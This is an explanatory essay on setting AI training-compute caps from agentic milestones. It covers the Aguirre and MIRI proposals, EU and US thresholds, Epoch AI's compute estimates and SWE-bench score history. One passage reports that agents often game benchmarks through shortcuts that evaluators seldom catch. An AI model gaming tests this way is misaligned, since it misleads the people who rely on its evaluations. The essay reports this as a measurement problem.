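# When AI became usefully agentic: milestones for setting limits on training compute

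## Why a compute cap needs a definition of agentic competence

Developers train a modern AI model by having a computer adjust billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well on a large body of data. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute cap is a rule that forbids training runs above a stated number of FLOP. People who fear that humanity will lose control of advanced AI have proposed several caps, and two of the most detailed proposals differ by a factor of a thousand.

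One use for a compute cap is to enforce a tool-only regime, which permits AI tools but forbids highly autonomous general systems. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues for such a regime. His *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023) called for hard limits on the computation used to train and run AI, and a longer version, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), described what should stay legal. He calls this Tool AI, meaning AI that people control and use, as opposed to AI that rivals or replaces them. He thinks the worst danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, great generality and high intelligence. He would therefore allow a bot that bids in auctions, which is autonomous but neither general nor very intelligent, and a program that plays superhuman Go, which is capable but narrow. He would also give doctors and biologists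 much stronger tools than they have now, and he thinks society would lose surprisingly little by stopping there.

Aguirre concedes that the three properties are hard to separate. Greatly increasing one in a system tends to raise the others, and a very general and capable model may be easy to make autonomous. Often this takes only a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run commands, use tools and take many steps. A rule against autonomy alone would have to cover everyone able to write such software, whereas very large training runs are fewer and easier to find.

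Although the worry is about what AI can do, compute is easier to limit than capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, explains why most plainly in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. MIRI would ideally limit capability itself, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain. They can calculate the FLOP beforehand from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, and outsiders who monitor the chips can check the figure. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that compute is easy to calculate and hard to cheat on, since a developer who cuts it generally ends up with a weaker model. Everyone in this debate admits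 that compute is a crude proxy for capability, because good data and algorithms can make a smaller run yield the better model.

FLOP counts are usually written as powers of ten, and each factor of ten is called an order of magnitude. If 10^22 FLOP were a one-kilometre walk, 10^24 would be 100 kilometres, 10^25 would be 1,000, and 10^27 would be 100,000, or two and a half times round the Earth. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, it would need about a century to reach 10^24.

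### The figures in law and in proposals

Governments have used compute thresholds to decide which AI developers have extra legal duties. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since rescinded, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers above it had to tell the government what they were training, how they protected the model from theft, and what their testers found when they tried to make it misbehave.

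Heim and Koessler approve of this kind of use. They want to use a threshold as a first filter to pick models for closer examination, then base the developer's obligations on what that finds. They argue that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a model needs.

A compute cap bans every training run above a set size, however harmless the resulting model might have been. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, is a draft treaty of this kind, to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval in advance, and inspectors could pause them. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, for instance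 through reinforcement learning on tasks. This limit matters because the treaty would let people keep using and adapting existing models, including those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement keeps all of these figures.

Aguirre's caps are much higher. The 2025 version of his essay, *Keep the Future Human*, proposes in the chapter *How to not build AGI* a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any model's output, and a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on how fast a model can run. Developers would have to report computation of at least 10^25 FLOP or speeds of at least 10^18 FLOP per second. Governments could adjust both caps.

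The table compares the training figures with the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Training compute | Relative to GPT-4 | Set or proposed by | Effect above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 1/2,000 | Scher and colleagues | Approval in advance, monitoring |
| 10^23 FLOP | 1/200 | MIRI | Ban, for post-training only |
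| 10^24 FLOP | 1/20 | Scher and colleagues | Ban |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1/2 | EU AI Act | Evaluation, reporting and security duties |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1/2 | Keep the Future Human | Reporting |
| 10^26 FLOP | 5 times | US executive order (rescinded) | Reporting |
| 10^27 FLOP | 50 times | Keep the Future Human | Ban |

MIRI counts about 30 models that had passed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by 2025, starting with GPT-4. MIRI's proposed limit would prevent anyone from training a new model of that size, while Aguirre's higher limit would have let the industry of early 2025 continue as it was. MIRI estimates that a run at its limit would cost around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, a run at Aguirre's limit would cost about a billion.

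### Where the numbers came from

In 2023 Aguirre based a compute estimate on what AI had already achieved. He wrote that people now knew roughly how much computation was enough to match typical human performance across a wide range of intellectual tasks. His figure was about 10^25 FLOP, the estimated scale of GPT-4, which did well on tests of mathematics, common sense, science and programming. He thought this number might mark the border between systems that compete with humans and systems that surpass them. But the estimate reflected how well AI answered questions, not how well it acted. In the same passage he noted that no such system could yet reason carefully and reliably through many steps by itself, which is much of what an agent has to do. He also didn't commit to the number as a legal limit, and his sample rules give the cap as "N" yottaFLOP (one yottaFLOP is 10^24 FLOP).

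Keep the Future Human proposes a cap of 10^27, a hundred times larger than Aguirre's earlier number and for a different reason. He justifies the new number only in a footnote, where he says that it exceeds the compute used to train any system so far, and that a larger or smaller number might prove justified as people learn how capability grows with compute. The cap now has the narrower aim of preventing a runaway to superintelligence. For artificial general intelligence (AGI) short of that, Aguirre relies on strict liability and licensing. He calls a compute limit a blunt tool that is unlikely to prevent disruptive AGI "unless it is quite low", but doesn't specify how low. A cap of 10^27 would therefore not produce a tool-only regime without the liability and licensing rules, and anyone who wants to achieve one through a compute cap alone needs a smaller number and a reason for it.

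MIRI says plainly that it has no such reason to offer, because nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. It also explains why scaling laws, the standard forecasting method, do not help. These laws are measured regularities between compute and a model's error in predicting text, and they let a company predict that error for a big model from small experiments. But the error means little until someone ties it to a test score and then shows that the score reflects ability in real work, which is notoriously difficult. The laws also hold only while algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving fast.

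MIRI had no estimate to go on, so it chose a number below the frontier as a precaution. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right thing to do is brake. The limit of 10^24 FLOP is below the training compute of two strong open models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. MIRI did not regard even the larger frontier models of that time as dangerous in the relevant sense. It set the limit lower because it was unsure how far off the danger was, and because the same amount of compute will produce more capable models by the time any treaty takes effect. It also had practical reasons. Hobbyists would not cross the monitoring line of 10^22 FLOP by accident. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster that could escape registration, would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, long enough that somebody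 might notice. MIRI calls the limit a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins, is too little for superintelligence.

Each of these figures makes sense relative to the largest models of its day. Heim and Koessler sort thresholds into those above, at and below the frontier. By that scheme, the US order and Aguirre's 2025 cap were above the frontier, the EU's presumption was roughly at it, and MIRI's ban was below it. None of the figures is based on the point at which AI systems became competent agents. MIRI comes closest by singling out automated AI research as a worrying ability, but AI systems did not yet have that ability when MIRI wrote, so it could not be used to set a number.

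A compute cap could be based on an agentic milestone: the amount of compute used to train the first AI systems that worked competently as agents. That amount can be estimated from past systems, though with some uncertainty, whereas nobody can confidently forecast how much compute superintelligence requires. The milestone would show where useful agents began, but not how far beyond them the danger starts. That may be the right thing to know for a tool-only regime, which aims to set its limit where tools end. But using the milestone requires a definition of a competent agent.

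### Agentic, competent and useful

The field has not agreed on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two industry definitions. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. A system that directs itself but fails at every task would meet the literal wording of Anthropic's definition but not OpenAI's.

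Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven older definitions and extract four properties, each a matter of degree:

- Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. It runs from A.0, where the system can act only as its user dictates, to A.5, where it does everything without oversight. At A.2 the user must stay ready to take over at any time. At A.3 the system does most tasks independently but needs the user's input for critical decisions.
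- Efficacy is the power to change things. It combines how much the system can alter its environment with how consequential that environment is, on a scale from E.0 for pure observation to E.5 for comprehensive control of physical surroundings.
- Goal complexity grows with the number of steps, choices, subgoals and constraints on the way to the goal. One rough measure is the length of the tasks a system can complete, set against the effort people need for similar tasks.
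- Generality is the breadth of tasks and domains in which the system can work.

The efficacy scale suits software agents badly. Its environments are simulated, physical, or "mediated", where the system affects the world only through people. An agent that changes code on a live server fits none of these categories well, because it acts on no physical object but has real consequences without a human intermediary. Most of the events that could mark the arrival of useful agents involve software, so autonomy and goal complexity are the more practical half of the scheme.

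Autonomy complicates a definition of agentic competence because developers choose how much of it an agent has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a system is designed to operate without its user, and grades it by the user's role. The user is an operator who directs everything at level 1, a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3, an approver at level 4, and an observer who can only watch at level 5. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted the same five levels to sort companies' in-house agents by risk. Feng and colleagues illustrate the developer's choice with an imaginary agent asked to study generative AI's effect on the US economy. They keep its model, tools and request fixed and show how it could work at each level. At level 1, the user plans the study and the agent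 suggests search terms. By level 3, the agent draws up the plan, does the reading and consults the user about direction.

If the same model can operate at any level of autonomy, then its training compute does not determine its autonomy, and no FLOP limit can regulate autonomy itself. This is a real objection to using compute caps for a tool-only regime. But autonomy without competence achieves little. A developer can let a weak model run unsupervised for a week and get nothing useful from it. More training compute tends to make models more successful at long, complicated tasks, and a cap can approximately limit that success.

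"Agentic", "competent" and "useful" need separate definitions. A system is agentic if it chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without step-by-step guidance. It is competent if it succeeds often enough at tasks of a stated difficulty, with skilled people as the usual standard of comparison. Usefulness is not among Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four properties or the five dimensions that Lassiter and Bent use to organise their survey, so it has its ordinary sense here: a system is useful if people get more or better work done with it than without it, after counting the time they spend instructing it and checking its output.

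AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is highly capable but not agentic. Aguirre lists it as matching human experts at its task, and biologists find it very useful, but it only takes in a sequence and returns a structure. Its training took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so even the strictest cap in the table would allow it, as intended under a tool-only regime.

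The 2025 version of Aguirre's essay offers a usable starting point for defining the systems such a regime would exclude. It defines autonomy as "strong" if a system can perform many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone can easily make it do so. The last clause covers scaffolds. Self-driving cars and trading bots meet this definition, but GPT-4 does not. The definition doesn't specify how many steps a task must have or how often the system must succeed.

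### What a milestone has to supply

For setting a cap, a milestone is a measurable event that people can take to mark the arrival of useful agentic competence. Its calibration point is the training compute it implies. Many impressive events make poor milestones.

The milestone must be tied to a date and a model. "Agents became useful in the course of a year" doesn't yield a FLOP figure, because the serious models of any one year can differ in training compute by an order of magnitude or more. Tests generally identify the model, since each score belongs to a named system. Adoption data is less useful because a firm may use several models at once and switch between them, so growth in customers can't be attributed to a particular model. Even a clear test leaves two candidates. The first crossing is the earliest publicly known system to reach the milestone. The lowest-compute crossing is the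 model with the least training compute known to have reached it at any date. A regulator who wants to keep everyone below the milestone has to use the lowest-compute crossing, since a cap set at the compute of the first crossing would still allow models that reach the milestone with less.

Setting a cap also requires knowing how much compute the model's training used. Developers often keep this secret, and when Scher and colleagues charted notable models against their thresholds, they had confident estimates for only some of them. Another difficulty is that the test measures a whole system, including the scaffold, while the FLOP figure covers only the model's training. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can have a very different profile depending on the tools and software around it. Heim and Koessler recommend judging a threshold by what models can do with all their enhancements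 in place, and suggest that regulators could add a margin of about an order of magnitude for future enhancements. On that view, a score achieved with an elaborate scaffold counts in full as evidence of what a model with that much training compute can do.

Agents often game benchmarks by finding shortcuts that raise their scores, and evaluators seldom detect or penalise this, according to work that Lassiter and Bent review. An inflated score makes competence appear to arrive too soon, usually in a smaller model, and so supports a stricter cap than the facts warrant. A test that marks correct answers wrong because its questions are faulty has the opposite effect.

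Relevance is the hardest requirement to judge, because it depends on what the cap is for. A system that can repair faults in ordinary software without supervision is agentic, and many people would pay for it, but it may not be very dangerous. Under the tiers in Aguirre's 2025 version, a system strong in two of his three properties needs registration, audits and a safety case, which is the developer's documented argument that the risk is acceptably low. Only systems strong in all three face the heaviest requirements. Someone who accepts that scheme could want the cap well above the amount of compute at which useful coding agents arrived. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, which consists largely of writing and running code, so by their reasoning the cap should be below that amount.

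## How much computation went into the models in question

Most companies with leading agents keep their training compute secret, so the FLOP figure for any milestone will usually be an outsider's estimate. The main source of these estimates is Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,700 models. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to the database, describes three methods, which differ a good deal in accuracy. The choice between them depends on what the developer has disclosed.

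### Counting operations, counting chips and reading test scores

Epoch prefers to count operations where it can. This takes two numbers: how many parameters the model has, and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it processed in training. Processing one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which gives the usual formula:

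training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is an open-weight model, meaning that Meta published its parameters. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Epoch AI lists. Some other models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. For those models, the formula includes only the parameters used for each token.

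The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the length of the run, the chip's peak speed and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Utilisation in large runs is typically 30 to 50%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other. GPT-4 is the standard example. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data examined by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips ran for 90 to 100 days. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow assumes 90 days, a peak of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 33% utilisation, and calculates a total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting operations gives the same answer, using GPT-4's reported 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens. The agreement is encouraging, but both calculations rely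 on second-hand reports, which may share an origin.

Epoch ranks the hardware method below counting because the hardware method usually requires assuming a utilisation rate. Reinforcement learning makes that rate harder to estimate, since the model spends much of the run generating attempts at tasks, which keeps chips less busy. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training at two Chinese companies. For reinforcement learning, it gives 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. This assumption alone could make a hardware estimate several times too high or too low for a run that is mostly reinforcement learning.

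When a developer discloses neither the model's size nor its hardware, Epoch infers the compute from test scores. It collects results on tests such as MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute it knows, and reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. The estimate is the median across all the tests. Epoch does not use this method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because they work through a problem at length before answering and that extra computation raises their scores.

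### Epoch's estimates

The table gives Epoch's mid-2025 estimates for the closed models that matter most to the choice of milestone.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's label | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Reported hardware and duration |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Test scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Test scores |
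| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Anthropic's remarks on cost |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision | Hardware, duration, xAI's statements |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Test scores |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Speculative | Comparison with earlier models |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Comparison with earlier models |

Epoch's guide gives error bands for a slightly different set of labels. "Confident" means there is a 90% probability that the true value lies within a factor of 3 either way. For "Likely" the factor is 10, and for "Speculative" it is about 31. The two schemes don't match exactly, as the guide uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate.

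The Claude figures depend heavily on a few remarks by Anthropic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". According to a note by the writer Ethan Mollick, reproduced in Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet also cost a few tens of millions of dollars and would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model. Epoch used the cost to derive a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the 3.4 × 10^25 in the table is roughly the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. Epoch had even less information about Claude Opus 4. It reasoned that Opus 4 was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and so almost certainly took more compute, probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

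Two methods give different estimates for GPT-4.5. The table's figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP is based on test scores. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending in 2024, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the low ends of both ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the high ends 5.6 × 10^26, which is two to nine times the table's figure. Even the smallest of these runs would match the table only if utilisation were about 20%. More likely, GPT-4.5 did worse on tests than a model trained with that much compute normally would, so the test-score method underestimated its compute. If the hardware figures are right, GPT-4.5 also exceeded 10^26 FLOP, a level that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3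 as the first to reach.

Compute estimates for the closed models of 2026 are mostly guesswork. One estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, posted on the forum page *My picture of the present in AI*, is about 10^27 FLOP. It assumes 300 megawatts of chips running for three months at 40% utilisation, and none of those figures comes from Anthropic. It also assumes that the chips used 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Epoch counts all operations equally, whatever the number format, so this assumption alone doubles the total.

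### Why test scores make a poor ruler

Epoch AI checked the test-score method on models whose compute it already knew. It removed each model in turn, fitted the curves to the rest and estimated the removed model's compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The worst error was for DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 4.6 × 10^24. The estimate was nearly twice the true figure for Qwen-2.5 72B and about two-thirds of the true figure for Llama 3.1-405B.

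An error like the one for DeepSeek-V2 would make a cap too loose. The method estimates the compute that a typical developer would need for a given set of scores, so its estimate is too high for a developer with better algorithms or data than its peers. Epoch tries to limit this by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. But if a closed model is as unusually efficient as DeepSeek-V2 was, a cap based on its estimated compute would be more than four times too high, and other developers could reach the milestone while staying well under the cap.

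Compute estimates based on test scores can also make a regulator's reasoning circular. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the first model to pass some test of agentic skill, and a regulator concludes that passing it takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That figure came from Claude's scores on other tests. It shows roughly how much compute other developers needed to match those scores, but provides no independent evidence of how much Anthropic used. Epoch's guide warns about this and says that analysts should exclude such estimates when they study how scores depend on compute.

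Estimating training compute from test scores is only partly circular, because the tests are mostly question-and-answer exams and the milestone is about acting. But the method is especially unreliable for finding how little compute the milestone takes. Two models with the same scores get the same estimate, even if one developer used a fifth of the other's compute, so the estimates hide the differences in efficiency that a regulator needs to find. The regulator can find them only by looking at models with published details, most of which are open-weight.

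### What the count leaves out

Even a developer with perfect records would have to decide what to count. Epoch AI's estimates add pre-training and post-training compute, according to an essay it wrote with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. They exclude supporting work such as generating training data. They also weight every FLOP equally, although some contribute far more to a model's abilities than others.

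Reinforcement learning can improve a model substantially while adding little to its training compute. Epoch's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, and that the extra training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. With that training and longer reasoning before answering, the score on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rose from 48% to 77%. Epoch argues that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Adding 10% to GPT-4o's estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would give 4.2 × 10^25, an increase far smaller than the error in the estimate.

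A separate limit on post-training, like the 10^23 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, would catch reasoning training that a limit on total compute would miss. Epoch's low estimate for the reasoning training of OpenAI's o-series is 1% of the base model's compute. For GPT-4o that would be 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly four times MIRI's limit. Epoch also found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and expected that reasoning training could soon make up most of the total.

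Distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate the internal outputs of a larger "teacher", is harder to account for. Current rules typically count only the student's training run. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Meta trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models partly from a much larger one called Behemoth. A student's low compute count may therefore leave out a large training run that the student depended on.

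Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on the cap. If suitable teachers already exist and people may go on using them, a developer can train a student without breaking the cap, and only the student's compute counts. If no teacher is available, somebody has to train one first, and their combined compute is closer to what the milestone requires. Aguirre's wording, which covers the total computation behind a model's output, seems to include the teacher. In his remarks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Amodei also said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training.

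Synthetic data raises the same problem, since a strong model may write the text on which a weaker one trains. Generating this text with GPT-4o for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, though Epoch calls phi-4 an extreme case. The EU's AI Act counts this compute towards a model's total, while the rescinded US order did not. According to Epoch, neither counts the compute used for reward models, which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

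Developers also spend heavily on experiments, failed runs and models they never release. Denain and Wu find that final training runs account for 9.6% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Their shares of FLOP may be somewhat higher, because experiments use chips less efficiently. A cap on individual runs would not affect most research and development spending as long as each experiment stayed below the cap. It is also reasonable to exclude compute outside the final run when calibrating the cap, since a later developer who knows what worked needn't repeat every failed attempt.

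Finally, training figures exclude the computation a model uses when people run it, such as a reasoning model's longer thinking, and the effect of the scaffold around the model. Epoch's example of a scaffold is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, which makes the underlying Claude model much better at programming without further training.

### Why GPT-5 was a smaller run than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's two main models of 2025 are evidence that the best agent of a period doesn't always come from the largest training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5, released in February, very likely took more compute to train than GPT-5, released in August. The essay gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5, so it doesn't establish how large the difference was.

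Epoch thinks this happened because reasoning training had become the cheaper way to improve a model. It roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. As an illustration, it supposes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. A model with $20 million of pre-training could then match it by spending the same $2 million on the newer kind of post-training. Epoch warns that the tenfold estimate is based on limited data and that the saving varies between tests.

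Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new post-training techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, though it could have done so in principle. A large model is slow and expensive to run through millions of practice tasks, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and more high-quality tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. This comparison covers only the final training run, and Epoch expects that GPT-5 took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

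GPT-5 was a better agent than GPT-4.5, despite being the smaller model. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page ranks it first among the 136 models Epoch tracked when it was released. The page gives GPT-5 a score of 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and a 50% time horizon of 3 hours 23 minutes, meaning that it completes half of the tasks that take skilled humans that long. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than "Claude 3.6 Sonnet", a nickname for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. His account is consistent with OpenAI's change of course.

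xAI's Grok 4 points the same way. Transformer describes it as a larger model than GPT-5 that reviewers did not find markedly better, and its time horizon on Epoch's page is 1 hour 50 minutes, little more than half of GPT-5's. A regulator who had set a cap in 2025 from the largest run of the moment would have left room for better agents than that run produced.

### How small a difference means anything

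For closed models, differences in estimated training compute of less than about a factor of three are too small to rely on. Epoch's most confident label allows an error of that size. The test-score method leads to the same figure. If two estimates are each off by a factor of 2.2 and their errors are independent, the ratio between them will typically be off by about a factor of three, because on a logarithmic scale the errors combine to √2 times the size of one.

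By this standard, the compute estimates for six of the eight models in the table are too close to tell apart. The estimate for GPT-4.5, the highest of the six, is three times that for GPT-4, the lowest, and GPT-4o and the three Claude Sonnets fall in between. Grok-3's listed estimate is clearly higher than all six. Claude Opus 4's may be too, but it is speculative. Other evidence can sometimes show which of two models used more compute when the estimates can't, as with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

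If an easy milestone pointed to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a harder one to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the listed compute would fall from 3.6 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. This wouldn't show that the harder milestone takes less compute, or even the same amount, because the true figures could differ by a factor of two in either direction and still be consistent with everything Epoch has published.

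## Milestones set by software engineering tests

Much of the record of how coding agents improved comes from a single test. *SWE-bench* (2023), by Carlos Jimenez and colleagues, collected 2,294 problems from 12 popular open-source Python projects. The best model they tried, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. By September 2026, the best model solved 97% of a cleaned-up selection of these problems, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard run by the AI testing company Vals AI. To base a compute cap on this record, a regulator would have to pick a score between those two, identify the first model to reach it, and explain why that score matters.

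### What the agent has to do

Each problem comes from a real fault report, or "issue", on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's repository (its complete set of files) as it stood just before somebody fixed the fault. It must produce a patch, which is a set of edits to the code.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the benchmark grades an agent's patch. The agent never sees the tests, which the project's programmers wrote to go with their own fix. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once it is repaired. Others already pass and should still pass after the repair, so they catch a patch that fixes one bug but causes another. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

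A typical problem comes from sympy, an algebra library whose kernS function turns text into a formula. A user reported that kernS crashed on "(2*x)/(x-1)" because it used a variable before giving it a value. The agent must find the function, work out why this input leaves the variable without a value, and fix the code without breaking how it handles other inputs. The hidden test makes the same call and checks that it returns the right formula. Anthropic described how an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled another problem. The model looked through the folders, wrote a short script that reproduced the fault, edited the source code, and ran the script again to check the fix. It submitted its patch after 12 steps, while some other runs took more than 100.

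Many of the original problems were unfair. In one, a user of the scikit-learn library complained that a function ignored an option. The programmers left the function that way but added a warning, and the hidden test checks for the warning's exact wording, which the user's complaint doesn't contain. OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 problems, three to each problem, and discarded the 68.3% that at least one of them found seriously faulty. From the rest, OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench released 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, which became the version on which AI developers usually report scores.

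The problems in SWE-bench Verified are mostly small jobs. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for Epoch AI, reports that annotators expected 39% of them to take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, another 52% to take between 15 minutes and an hour, and only three problems to take more than four hours. Nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. A high score is therefore evidence that an agent can make small repairs to well-known Python projects from a clear description.

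### When systems crossed each score

The table gives the earliest known crossings on Verified by models that the public could use.

| Score | Date | Model | Scaffold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Before Verified existed | Unclear | Unclear | None |
| 33% | August 2024 | GPT-4o | Agentless | 33.2% |
| 50% | October to December 2024 | Probably the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenHands, or one whose makers kept it secret | Above 49% |
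| 70% | February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's custom scaffold | 70.2% |
| 80% | November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's own | 80.9% |

The 15% milestone makes sense only on the original, harder set. Amazon (2024) said that its coding agent led that leaderboard in May 2024 with 13.82%, and OpenAI gives the top score on 5 August as 20%, so the top score passed 15% between those dates. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) found that entries on the Verified leaderboard dated before August 2024 carry the dates of earlier submissions to SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the original.

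When SWE-bench Verified came out, GPT-4o already scored above 33% on it, compared with 16% on the original SWE-bench using the same scaffold. Scores of 15% on SWE-bench and 33% on SWE-bench Verified therefore indicate almost the same level of skill, so a milestone is useful only if it names the version of the test.

SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 49% in October 2024, up from 33.4% for the previous version. Anthropic put the previous best at 45% and wrote that no model had yet passed 50%. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (Ganhotra, 2024) shows that Anthropic's entry had fallen to ninth place by 28 December. With eight systems ahead of 49%, the leaders had almost certainly passed 50%. The same Claude model was in third place, running inside OpenHands, an open-source scaffold. The makers of the top two systems had published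 no details of how they worked, so it is uncertain which model was first.

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that an early version of o3 had scored above 70%, but it didn't release o3 until April 2025, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the first entry at 70% that outsiders could check. The 80% milestone comes from Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, which compiles Anthropic's reported scores. Progress had slowed by then, with the last five scores on that list rising by less than nine points in nine months.

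The models at 33%, 50% and 70% are GPT-4o and two versions of Claude Sonnet, whose estimated training compute is too similar to tell apart.

### One model on both sides of the line

At each of the four thresholds that can be dated using Verified, the choice of scaffold alone can determine whether a model passes. The first three cases below come from Brand and Denain, and the fourth comes from Vals AI.

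| Threshold | Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | GPT-4o | 23% with SWE-agent | 33.2% with Agentless |
| 50% | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% with Epoch AI's tools | 57.6% with Agentless |
| 70% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% with a standard scaffold | 70.2% with a custom one |
| 80% | GPT-5.5 | 76.4% with Codex | 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent |

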